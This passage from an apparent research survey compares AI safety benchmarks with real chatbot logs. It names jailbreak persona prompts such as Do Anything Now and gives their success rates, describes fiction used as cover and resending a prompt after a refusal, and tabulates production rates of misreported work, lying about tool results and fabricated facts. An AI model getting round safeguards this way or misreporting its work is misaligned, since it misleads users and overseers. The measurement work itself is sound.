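*W* is 1 when every test ranks the models in the same order. For the eleven models with complete data, it was 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), and Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse a safety ranking.

That conclusion may be too strong. Four unrelated rankings would give a *W* of 0.25 on average, so 0.10 is lower than chance would usually produce. Part of the reason is that ten of the eleven models tied at zero on InjecAgent, so it hardly ranked them.

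The AgentDojo scores are also odd. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the planted instructions in 100% of AgentDojo cases and in none of the InjecAgent cases, although both test the same kind of attack. Grok 4.20 had the worst score of the eleven on the other three tests and the best on AgentDojo. Reading the AgentDojo scoring scale backwards would produce this pattern. If the scores were reversed, Grok would come last on all four tests.

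Li and colleagues considered whether the perfect scores were an artefact, but concluded that the vulnerability was genuine because models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The rankings would be just as consistent if the scale were reversed. They have released their results, so someone could check whether it was.

Even if the tests agreed with one another, they might not predict harm in real use. Li and colleagues found that nobody had validated these benchmarks against data on real incidents, so it is unknown whether a model that fails twice as often on one would cause twice as many accidents. A researcher could start with the public record of sessions with GitHub's cloud agent, which includes the jobs that went badly, and count the destructive actions by several models to see whether the benchmarks rank them in the same order.

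## Fiction, role-play and creative writing in real requests

Real users who ask for fiction mostly just want a story, whereas safety testers mostly encounter fiction as a trick in which someone tells the model to play a character who ignores the rules. Published figures for the share of requests involving fiction and role-play range from under 1% to more than 60%, so it is hard to say how often real users ask for them.

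Headings like "creative writing" and "role-play" can cover four different activities. In story writing, the user wants a text, which may be their own draft with better dialogue or a new story to read. In interactive role-play, the user and the model take turns speaking and acting as characters. In companionship, the user mainly wants someone to talk to. In fictional cover, the user wants something the model would normally refuse, so they put the request inside a story.

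Most real requests for fiction and role-play are harmless. One WildChat visitor, whose prompts appear in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, spent more than 30 conversations on a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. On Claude.ai, *Clio* found a cluster of users who had the model act as Dungeon Master, the person who describes the world and manages the rules in a tabletop role-playing game. A Dungeon Master needs to stay in character to run the game well, but many jailbreak tests count staying in character as a failure.

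### How common fiction is

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | "Assisting or creative writing", among the first messages of 1,000 English WildChat conversations | 61.9% |
| *AI Fiction in the Wild* | Any request for fiction, among 573,453 English WildChat conversations | 34% |
| *AI Fiction in the Wild* | The same, with one conversation per user | 7.1% |
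| Deshmukh and colleagues | Requests for stories, among 2.56 million English prompts in the larger WildChat release | 10.8% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Fiction and poems, among ChatGPT messages | At most about 6% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Games and role-play, among ChatGPT messages | 0.4% |

The 61.9% is the easiest figure to discount because its category is so broad. The 34% comes from a model that used the first three exchanges of each conversation to classify whether the user had asked for anything imaginative or speculative. This broad definition includes questions like "What if Arya was a Lady?", about a character in *Game of Thrones*. To check the model, the researchers labelled 300 conversations themselves. The model identified 94% of the conversations they considered fiction, and they agreed with 97% of its fiction labels.

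A search for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" gave a similar figure, 35%. This does little to confirm the first figure, because the two methods agreed on only about half of the conversations. The word search picked up requests for computer scripts and missed stories that used none of the four words, and these errors happened to cancel out.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) counted individual prompts instead of conversations and excluded those under 20 words. In a check of 100 hand-labelled prompts, its model missed no stories, but 22% of the prompts it labelled as stories weren't. The true share of stories may therefore be nearer 8% than 10.8%. The larger release also contains the bulk scripts that arrived from late 2024, which would make stories a smaller part of the total.

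The 6% for ChatGPT is an upper limit calculated from other figures. Chatterji and colleagues rank fiction as the least common of five kinds of writing, and report that fiction and personal messages, the two kinds that produce new text, together make up a third of all writing. Fiction is therefore at most a sixth of writing. Writing fell from 36% of messages to 24% during the study, so fiction's share of messages is probably well below 6%.

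### Why the figures differ

*AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that 2% of the WildChat users who asked for fiction account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. These roughly 200 people each had more than 750 conversations over 13 months, and their stories make up over a quarter of the English log. One user sent thousands of variations of a single prompt for fan fiction about the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, as Outlook Respawn's *Study Finds AI Fiction Is Dominated by Power Users* reports.

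ChatGPT presumably has users like this too. Fiction's share of its use depends on how common they are among its weekly users, who numbered 700 million by July 2025, and WildChat can't show that. WildChat's chatbot was free and anonymous and had looser limits than ordinary ChatGPT, so it was an obvious place to go for 750 stories.

People who want role-play also have products made for it. Character.AI, where users create characters and talk to them, has more than 20 million monthly users, over half of them from Generation Z or Generation Alpha. Chatterji and colleagues excluded anyone who gave their age as under 18, so their 0.4% figure leaves out part of the age group that seems keenest on role-play.

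The measured amount of fiction also depends on whether a study counts conversations or messages. Deshmukh and colleagues linked each story prompt to the most similar earlier one, and in 94.2% of cases the earlier version was in a different conversation. These users edit the prompt and start a new chat, so 30 drafts of one story count as 30 conversations, while the same 30 changes requested in a single chat count as one conversation with 30 messages.

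Counting in tokens would push role-play's share up sharply, because a chat model usually receives the whole conversation again with every new message. Suppose each turn adds 300 tokens. At turn *t* the model handles about 300 × *t* tokens, so a role-play of *n* turns uses

300 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

tokens in total. For 100 turns, that is about 1.5 million. A hundred separate questions of the same length use 30,000 between them, so the role-play is half of the messages and 98% of the tokens. A company that reports its traffic in tokens could truthfully describe role-play as enormous while another that counts messages describes it as a niche.

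Companionship is harder still to measure. Chatterji and colleagues treat the 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection as evidence that it is fairly rare. But that category also includes requests for advice about human relationships, such as how to apologise to a sister. Messages from someone who chats to ChatGPT every evening out of loneliness might instead be counted as greetings and small talk, which is a separate category. The 1.9% could therefore overestimate or underestimate companionship.

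ChatGPT's consumer plans received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even a 0.4% share is roughly ten million role-play messages a day, and 1.9% is about 50 million.

### Seven prompts that circulate online

Safety researchers have studied fictional cover more than any other activity. Most of the copied jailbreak prompts that Zhao and colleagues found in WildChat tell the model to take on a named persona. The table below covers the seven most prominent. Zhao and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if either OpenAI's moderation tool or Detoxify, an open classifier, flagged the reply.

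| Prompt | Uses | Users (IP addresses) | Uses per user | Flagged replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

The seven prompts appeared 9,845 times, from at most 1,297 addresses, or 0.6% of the addresses in the log. Multiplying uses by success rates gives about 5,100 flagged replies. The whole log has roughly 174,000 flagged replies, so direct replies to these prompts make up about 3% of them. Personas account for more than this, because the estimate leaves out later replies in the same conversations and jailbreaks that users wrote themselves.

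The gap between 16% and 71% says little about which prompt is the better jailbreak. Narotica exists to produce explicit stories, which these classifiers are good at noticing. Someone might use Do Anything Now to get a rude opinion or a confident prediction about the stock market, and neither classifier looks for those. The table also lacks a baseline, namely how often the same request would have worked without the persona. Models refused only about 23% of the explicit story prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues collected, so many users could presumably have just asked. (Some of those prompts did contain jailbreaks.)

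Users who try a jailbreak usually do so from the first prompt. Of the chains of revised prompts that contained a jailbreak, 83.1% opened with one. In Deshmukh and colleagues' data, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal on a sensitive subject repeated the previous prompt word for word within two hours, compared with 8% after a reply that wasn't a refusal.

For the average user, about 36% of those resends got past the refusal. Among people who tried both, resending worked 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% in the same one, perhaps because the model in a new conversation couldn't see that it had refused. A safety test that sends each prompt once records only the first refusal. Based on these figures, very roughly 6% of refusals on sensitive requests turn into an answer at the first resend.

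### Why fiction is hard to score

Fiction accounts for most of the flags in WildChat, mainly because so much of it is sexual. Classifiers flagged content in 94,870 English conversations, and 67,744 of these (71%) involved fiction. They flagged 35% of fiction conversations and about 7% of the rest. An estimate of harmful requests based on these flags would therefore largely count requests for flagged fiction.

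Some of those flags are right, but it is often hard to tell which from the text alone. In a thriller scene, for example, a kidnapped chemist might explain how she would make a poison. If the reply describes her shaking hands and the bitter smell, it is full of alarming words but teaches the reader nothing usable. If it gives correct quantities and temperatures, a reader could follow it as a recipe. The words most likely to trigger a classifier can be the same in both versions, but only the second gives steps that would work outside the story.

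Mistakenly flagging harmless fiction can look silly. Anthropic illustrated its classifiers' false positives with made-up game statistics for a paladin who has a flaming greatsword and does extra damage to the undead. If the system had been told that the message came from a Dungeons & Dragons game, it would presumably have let it through. But a system that allows anything framed as fiction would also let through harmful requests framed that way. Anthropic's classifiers already missed most conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play.

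The three researchers who labelled the 300 WildChat conversations agreed less about which were explicit (Cohen's kappa of 0.80) than about which were fiction (0.90). Their model found only 69% of the conversations they considered explicit. It labelled 27% of WildChat's fiction explicit, while Deshmukh and colleagues' model labelled 43.5% of the fiction in the later release explicit.

Known error rates explain part of that difference. If a model labels a share *L* of items as explicit, a fraction *p* of its labels are right, and it finds a fraction *c* of the truly explicit items, the true share is

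*L* × *p* ÷ *c*

The corrections raise 27% to about 33% and lower 43.5% to about 40%. The remaining seven-point gap could come from the later dates, from counting prompts instead of conversations, or from Deshmukh and colleagues' inclusion of fetish content and body humour. Both corrections rest on small hand-labelled samples, so the gap may not be meaningful.

Even with perfect labels, whether an explicit reply is a failure depends on the developer's rules. Anthropic's rules forbid explicit sexual content on Claude, so an explicit love scene between two adults breaks them. Out of 100,000 story prompts with the mix that Deshmukh and colleagues found, 43,500 would be explicit, and models would answer about 33,500 of them. Under a rule like Anthropic's, nearly all of those answers would be failures. If the developer allowed explicit fiction about adults, most of the answers would be correct,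 and some of the roughly 10,000 refusals would be over-refusals.

### How tests treat fiction

Benchmarks drawn from real logs can inherit this confusion. Zheng and colleagues built a safety benchmark from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They called a conversation a jailbreak attempt if the moderation classifier flagged any user message in it, and a success if it flagged any reply. They then took the top five attempts from each of ten models and ran these 50 conversations on several models. Vicuna-13B, an open model, produced a flagged reply in 66% of them, and Llama-2-13B-chat in 16%.

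By that definition, a user who politely asks for an erotic story and gets one has carried out a successful jailbreak. The 50 conversations may therefore include both ordinary story requests and requests that use fiction as cover. Llama-2's lower score could mean that it resists manipulation better, or only that it refuses to write erotica. Zheng and colleagues also found that it refused nearly every request to label text for moderation, which favours the second explanation.

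Tests of ordinary fiction mostly measure quality. Their prompts come from film synopses, a Reddit forum for writing ideas, and exercises in finishing a very short story. These prompts are short and fixed, whereas story prompts in WildChat have a median length of 114 words and users revise them repeatedly. *AI Fiction in the Wild* adds that such tests often mark stories down for being predictable, though many of these users seem to enjoy predictability.

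Deshmukh and colleagues tried to make the prompts more realistic. They sorted 165,846 real edits by what users changed, and about 40% concerned the plot. Then they had a model propose up to five edits of these kinds to a prompt, apply them, and write a story from each version. For each edit, they measured how much the wording and meaning changed in both the prompt and the story.

They compared these numbers with those of 500 real edits, using the straight-line distance between the two sets of four. The average distance was 0.15, compared with 0.28 when the model made small, varied edits with no list of types, and 0.74 for Luminate, an existing tool that varies stories along dimensions a model invents.

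This is a good result, but the four numbers measure only how much an edit changes things, so an edit that moved the story just as far in a direction no user would choose would score equally well. The researchers also used WildChat both to derive their list of edit types and to test it, so the list may suit WildChat's users better than others.

Safety testers could use the same method by taking a harmless story prompt, changing one character's culture or one plot event, and checking whether the model starts refusing. Models refused 1.9% of the non-explicit story prompts in the log, and this test could show which details triggered those refusals.

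The method would not cover long role-play, because it edits opening prompts and doesn't simulate the rest of the conversation. Testing long role-play would require a simulated user who continues it for dozens of turns.

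## Harms that are common in use and harms that are commonly tested

The harmful requests classifiers find in public logs are mostly sexual, while safety test sets focus more on crime, cyberattacks and weapons. The failures OpenAI finds most often in ChatGPT fall into none of these categories. The most common is presenting something as true when the model's own written reasoning indicates that it isn't.

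### Flagged requests

Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers on WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05%. Both flagged only 3.73%, little more than a third of the 10.46% that at least one flagged. The researchers checked examples that only one classifier had flagged and judged most of them toxic.

Each classifier therefore misses a lot, and the overlap gives a rough idea of how much. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by counting how many they catch twice. If the two classifiers miss messages independently and every flag is right, the toxic share of user turns is

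8.12% × 6.05% ÷ 3.73% ≈ 13%

Both classifiers probably tend to catch the same crude messages and miss the same veiled ones, which would make the true share higher. False positives would make it lower, and some are bound to occur because the researchers set a low threshold for Detoxify.

Sexual content made up 88.51% of the user turns that OpenAI's classifier flagged. Since the classifier flagged 6.05% of user turns, sexual content should account for 5.35% of them, but the WildChat paper's breakdown by category lists it at 5.93% of turns. The breakdown may count turns in which either the user's message or the reply was flagged. On either figure, sexual content was by far the most commonly flagged category.

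| Label | WildChat, share of turns | LMSYS-Chat-1M, flagged conversations | Share of flagged LMSYS conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 5.93% | 33,968 | 62% |
| Harassment | 0.70% | 21,167 | 39% |
| Violence | 0.79% | 9,499 | 17% |
| Hate | 0.14% | 3,591 | 7% |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 863 | 2% |

The LMSYS figures come from Zheng and colleagues, who found 54,427 flagged conversations in their log of a million. One conversation can have several labels, so the last column adds up to more than 100%. Harassment is much more prominent in LMSYS than in WildChat. The LMSYS log has 62 conversations with harassment for every 100 with sexual content, while WildChat has about 12 harassment turns for every 100 sexual ones. This may be because many LMSYS visitors came to test the models, and trying to get a chatbot to insult someone is an obvious way to do that.

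The flagged share also depends on which model people used. Users sent a flagged message in 23% of LMSYS conversations with Vicuna-33B, but in only about 3% of those with Vicuna-13B or Llama-2-13B-chat. Vicuna-33B accounted for 3% of the conversations in the log but at least 13% of the flagged ones. People who wanted explicit material presumably stayed with the model that would write it.

People who label messages by hand find more harm than a classifier that is cautious about flagging it. In a trial with 720 ToxicChat messages, Lin and colleagues judged 7.22% to be toxic, close to the 7.1% in the finished dataset. OpenAI's classifier at the time missed so many of the toxic messages that relying on it would have put the share at about 1%.

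### Harmful replies

A flagged request does little damage if the model handles it well, so the rate of harmful replies has to be measured separately. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.4 in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. The table lists all 20 categories they tracked. "Content" means material that OpenAI disallows, and "conduct" covers what the researchers call misaligned actions and one category for signs that the model believes it is being tested.

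| Category | Kind | What the grader counts | Per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Conduct | Presenting information as true when the model's reasoning indicates it isn't | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work | Conduct | Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Conduct | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 246.8 |
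| Lying about tools | Conduct | Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | Content | Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 |
| Harassment | Content | Abuse or threats against a person or group | 63.4 |
| Hate | Content | Abuse or violent content aimed at protected classes | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | Conduct | Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 35.2 |
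| Claimed experiences | Conduct | Claiming first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts | 34.5 |
| Emotional reliance | Content | Encouraging harmful dependence on the assistant | 32.1 |
| Needless confirmation | Conduct | Asking for confirmation instead of doing the task | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | Content | Helping with violent harm or related crime | 15.9 |
| Violence | Content | Disallowed graphic depictions of violence or injury | 13.7 |
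| Sexual content involving minors | Content | Any disallowed content of this kind | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Content | Helping with other illegal conduct | 11.4 |
| Claimed background work | Conduct | Claiming to be working in the background | 8.3 |
| Mental health | Content | Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 |
| Extremism | Content | Praise, propaganda or help for extremist causes | 4.6 |
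| Self-harm | Content | Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 |
| Evaluation awareness | Conduct | Stating in its reasoning that it is in a test | 2.2 |

Fabricated facts alone are more common than all eleven content categories combined, which add up to 311.5 per 100,000. If some replies fall into two content categories, the true total is lower and the gap is wider. The nine conduct categories add up to 1,132.8 per 100,000, but they probably overlap much more, since a reply that invents a search result could count as a fabricated fact, a lie about a tool and misrepresented work.

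The definition of a fabricated fact is narrow. The grader reads the model's reasoning and counts a statement only if the reasoning indicates that it isn't true. A wrong date for a battle doesn't count if the model gave it by mistake. False statements of all kinds must therefore be more common than 322 per 100,000, perhaps much more common.

The smallest rates are the least certain. The self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 amounts to only about 26 replies in the whole sample, so a few grading errors could change it a lot.

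The ranking of the categories also changes from one release to the next. Disallowed sexual content appeared 69.4 times per 100,000 turns with GPT-5, then 53.0 with GPT-5.1, 88.7 with GPT-5.2 and 110.2 with GPT-5.4. Harassment more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which briefly put it ahead of sexual content. Lying about tools rose from 65.0 with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4. Weekly rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than the typical change between models, so the table describes only one model in one fortnight.

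Sexual content is the most common label among both WildChat's flagged requests and GPT-5.4's disallowed replies, and self-harm is the least common of the five labels they share. Violence is more common than harassment and hate among the requests but less common than either among the replies. One possible reason is that an ordinary request that a classifier would not flag, such as one for help with a furious message to an ex, can lead to an abusive reply.

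### What test sets contain

HarmBench has a very different mix. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) uses 300 of its 400 prompts, divided as follows.

| HarmBench category | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 67 | 22% |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 22% |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 19% |
| Harassment and bullying | 25 | 8% |
| Other harm | 22 | 7% |

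Cybercrime and chemical or biological harm together make up 41% of the prompts. Sexual content, hate and self-harm have no separate categories, although a few such prompts may be among the 22 in "other harm". The misinformation prompts are requests to write something false, so a model can score perfectly by refusing them and still invent facts when someone asks an innocent question about a medicine.

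SORRY-Bench has a base set of 440 unsafe instructions spread evenly across its classes, according to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), which draws on it for harmful queries. This gives a rare harm as much influence on the score as a common one. If a test set were balanced across the five labels in WildChat, self-harm would make up 20% of the prompts, about 30 times its share of the flags in that log.

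The mix of harms in a test can affect how different two models look. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* tests three versions of Mistral-Large on the HarmBench prompts. One version, labelled VA, complied with 14.0% of them, and another, labelled SA, complied with 20.7%. Most of that gap comes from cybercrime, where VA complied with nine prompts and SA with 24. Without the cybercrime prompts, the rates would be 14.2% and 16.3%. On harassment, VA complied with one prompt and SA with none, so a test made only of harassment prompts would make SA look safer, though a difference of one prompt out of 25 is very weak evidence.

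Tests of longer conversations also differ greatly from ordinary use. In the multi-turn test in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, every conversation has at least one harmful turn, and in about half of them the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests across that report's safety tests. A user would probably see Beam refuse or redirect a far smaller share of requests, because so few ordinary requests are harmful.

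OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, past user prompts that made earlier models misbehave, cover most of the same content categories as its production data. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the violence prompts and 6.7% of the sexual ones, but in production, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violence. The model didn't fail on any prompts about extremism or non-violent wrongdoing, yet both kinds of failure occurred in production.

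Companies also test separately whether a model would help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. None of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked is specific to either subject, so the production data can't show how often ChatGPT users ask for such help or get it.

### Weighting failures by frequency

Yu and colleagues weighted AIR 2024 failure rates by each category's share of WildChat. For Claude 3 Haiku, expected failures on sexual requests were about ten times as frequent as those on violence and extremism. The ratio was between 5 and 14 for all 20 models they compared, whether strict or lax.

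The table in the paper's main text gives violence a higher frequency than sexual content, but the rows for these two categories are swapped. The appendix gives sexual content the higher frequency, and multiplying 19.4% by 5.93% gives 1.15%, which confirms the appendix version.

OpenAI's production rates now allow a rough check on this method. The last column below combines the GPT-5.4 rows that best fit each category. Sexual content includes the row on minors, and violence includes violent wrongdoing and extremism.

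| Category | Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate on AIR 2024 | Share of WildChat | Expected failures per 100,000 | GPT-5.4 in use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 | 122.5 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 | 34.2 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 | 3.7 |

Weighting correctly identifies the categories at the top and bottom of the list, but its estimated rates are far off. Its rate for sexual failures is more than nine times GPT-5.4's, and its rate for hate is less than a fifth of GPT-5.4's. The comparison is loose because the models come from different companies and years, WildChat's users were unusually interested in erotica, and OpenAI's graders apply OpenAI's rules. Even so, the low estimate for hate points to a weakness in the method, which counts only failures that begin with a flagged request. A model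 can also write something hateful in response to a request that no classifier flagged.

Yu and colleagues suggest that test authors use such weights either to choose prompts in proportion to real traffic or to report weighted figures beside the usual ones. The first option would waste most of the test on prompts that models handle easily. The second takes almost no extra work if the author publishes the failure rate for each category. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a model on each hazard as well as overall, so a reader can see which hazards caused a poor overall grade.

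### Harms without a label

Any weighting scheme misses the harms missed by the classifier that supplied the shares. The version of OpenAI's classifier behind the public-log figures sorts text into five categories: sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. A polite request for an invoice that looks as if it came from someone else's supplier fits none of them, and neither does a request for software that records a partner's messages. The 88.51% figure therefore covers only harms that fit the five categories and doesn't measure how common fraud or stalking is.

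The classifier also misses harm that does fit its labels. Zheng and colleagues built a test from 110 messages in their log, most of them toxic messages the classifier had missed. They scored several models with F1, which combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of harmful messages it finds. A perfect score is 1. The next version of OpenAI's classifier scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71. Because the test consists mostly of the earlier version's misses, 0.36 understates how well the newer version works on ordinary messages. But the missed messages were real, and the log's flagged totals leave them out.

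The labelling instructions in *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge conversations with AI companions, include control and manipulation alongside sexual behaviour, aggression, substance abuse and self-harm. They also cover the AI's behaviour towards the user, whereas the moderation classifier labels each message by its content. An AI companion could make someone feel guilty for going out with friends without writing anything the classifier would flag. However, the judge in *AICompanionBench* must choose one category per conversation, so if a conversation is both sexual and manipulative, one of those harms is not counted.

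### Emotional reliance and mental health

Few requests in this area look harmful. A user who writes "you're the only one who gets me" has broken no rule, and the harm depends on whether the model encourages the dependence. Emotional reliance was still the fourth most common of GPT-5.4's eleven types of content failure, at 32.1 per 100,000 turns, twice the rate of help with violent wrongdoing. The rate of emotional reliance with GPT-5.2 was 12.6. Replies that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000 turns.

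OpenAI also estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, another 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and difficult to detect and measure. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes changes it made to ChatGPT with advice from more than 170 mental health experts.

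Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. On that basis, about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Raicu also quotes OpenAI's figure that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.07% of users. Both figures can be true because people in distress also ask about things like recipes and train times. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 26 messages a week each on average, so the figures imply roughly four messages with these signs a week for each affected person. A safety team that measured only the share of messages would find a rate one seventh of the rate among users.

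Comparing 0.01% of messages, or 10 per 100,000, with the 5.2 replies per 100,000 that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs does not show that ChatGPT mishandles half of these conversations. The first figure is from 2025 and the second from March 2026, when the model was different. The graders also looked for different things. A reply can reinforce someone's paranoid theory about a neighbour even if the user's message shows no signs of an emergency.

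The test results on these subjects are just as hard to convert into a rate of harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance with OpenAI's guidelines rose from 27% to 92% on psychosis-related prompts and from 77% to 91% on suicide-related ones. It also reports that the share of non-compliant replies fell by 65 to 80%, depending on the topic. The compliance figures imply falls of 89% and 61%, so the two sets of figures presumably come from different samples of conversations.

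### Severity

Counting failures treats an invented train time and a set of instructions for suicide as equally bad. To compare total harm, a tester also needs *s*ₖ, the average harm done by one failure of kind *k*. Using the earlier symbols for each kind's share of traffic and failure probability, the expected harm per request is

*H* = Σₖ *w*ₖ × *f*ₖ × *s*ₖ

At GPT-5.4's rates, fabricated facts and self-harm failures would do equal total harm if one self-harm failure were 87 times as bad as one fabricated fact. Most people would probably put the ratio far above 87, since many fabricated facts are trivial and a self-harm failure can contribute to a death. A failure that happened once in ten million turns would do as much total harm as disallowed sexual content if each instance were about 11,000 times as bad. Useful help with a biological weapon could easily be worse than that. Testers therefore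 have good reason to put a lot of effort into testing for weapons help, even if almost nobody asks about weapons.

Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. The other 22 relied on their creators' judgement or a model's ratings, or gave no explanation.

Yu and colleagues tested severity weights in a small benchmark on American teenagers' mental health. With experts' help, they assigned weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 to the four levels of need on a clinical scale, so the most serious cases count ten times as much as mild ones. To estimate harm, they combined these weights with how common each problem is and how many teenagers use each chatbot. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave an inadequate reply 12.5% of the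 time. The estimated harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, mostly because the researchers assumed ChatGPT had 59% of this use and Claude 3%. This estimate is useful for deciding which product to fix first, but it would be unfair as a measure of which model is safer.

In a second example, Yu and colleagues estimate severity in dollars. They imagine a service with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day, or 3.65 million queries a year. They assume that 1% are jailbreaks aimed at copyrighted text, a figure borrowed from the share of WildChat conversations with the well-known persona prompts. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of such prompts in HarmBench, which gives 219 infringing replies a year. From the numbers of US copyright cases and takedown notices, they estimate that about 0.2% of infringements end in a lawsuit, or 0.4 lawsuits a year for this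 service. With a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that many jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright. A less obvious problem is that the $31,591 award is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost needs the ordinary average, and a few awards run into millions. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about $400,000. The expected cost then comes to nearly $180,000 a year for the same model, users and failure rate. The average copyright award can at least be estimated from court records, but there are no such records for an engineered pandemic, so its severity figure is a guess, and that guess largely determines how much testing the category deserves.

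## Length, typing errors, pasted text and code

People send chatbots anything from a single word to an entire contract, while most safety test prompts are about a sentence long. The average user message is 296 tokens in WildChat, about 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 19 in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a set of conversations that crowd workers wrote for training assistants.

| Collection | Mean tokens per user message | Standard deviation | Turns per conversation |
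|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd-written data | 19 | – | 2.3 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 70 | 143 | 2.02 |
| ShareGPT | 94 | 626 | 3.51 |
| ShareChat | 135 | 1,821 | 4.62 |
| WildChat | 296 | 1,609 | 2.54 |
| WildChat-4.8M, without flagged conversations | 1,993 | 8,800 | 1.61 |

The standard deviation of message length in WildChat is more than five times the mean. Because lengths can't be negative, a spread that wide requires a few very long messages. For example, if 97 messages have 20 tokens each and three have 9,220, the mean is 296 and the standard deviation is about 1,570, which is close to WildChat's. No message in this example is close to 296 tokens long, and the three long ones contain 93% of the text.

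A median would be more useful, but Zhao and colleagues don't give one. If message lengths follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for quantities with a few very large values, the median is

mean ÷ √(1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²)

This gives about 53 tokens for WildChat and 31 for LMSYS-Chat-1M, so typical messages in the two logs may be much closer in length than the averages suggest. The estimate is rough. The same formula gives a median of ten tokens for ShareChat, which seems too low and suggests that a few very long messages distort its figures.

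Language may also explain part of the difference between the two logs. In WildChat, 53% of turns are in English, compared with 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the tokenizer used for the token counts generally splits text in other languages into more tokens.

Messages average 1,993 tokens in the larger WildChat release, and subtracting the first release implies that the later messages average more than 3,000. Bulk scripts sent much of the later traffic, and a script can paste a whole article every time, so the increase probably has little to do with people writing more.

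### Short requests to coding agents

Chatbot users usually have to paste in their code to ask about a broken program, but a coding agent opens the files itself. Its user can write "the login test fails again" and the model still receives thousands of lines. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a software project in which an agent received 2,801 human prompts over 70 days, and more than 80% of them were 100 words or shorter. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that people explain less when the agent has already loaded background documents.

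The model's input is far longer than what the user types. *TraceDance* (2026) reports that the average Claude Code session in its collection had 5.8 user messages and ended with 62,309 tokens of context, which is all the text the model was working from at that point. If each message were 100 words long, the user's messages would make up a little over 1% of the context. Most of the rest presumably came from files, command output and the model's own earlier work.

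The software around an agent also sends messages that logs label "user", such as reminders and scheduled check-ins. In sessions with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, people wrote an average of 3.3 of the 10.7 input messages, so counting every "user" message as a request would give more than three times the number people made. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found the same kind of software-generated text in the input to three deployed products over a day of traffic, which included 35,037 coding sessions.

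Some sessions are also very long. In *TraceLab* (2026), the average coding session has more than nine requests, and one session in a hundred has about 137 or more. Each request leads to around eight steps, so a session of 137 requests would have over a thousand steps.

### Turns per conversation

In WildChat, 59% of conversations stop after one turn, but they contain only 23% of all turns. The 3.7% of conversations with more than ten turns contain at least 16% of all turns, since each has at least 11.

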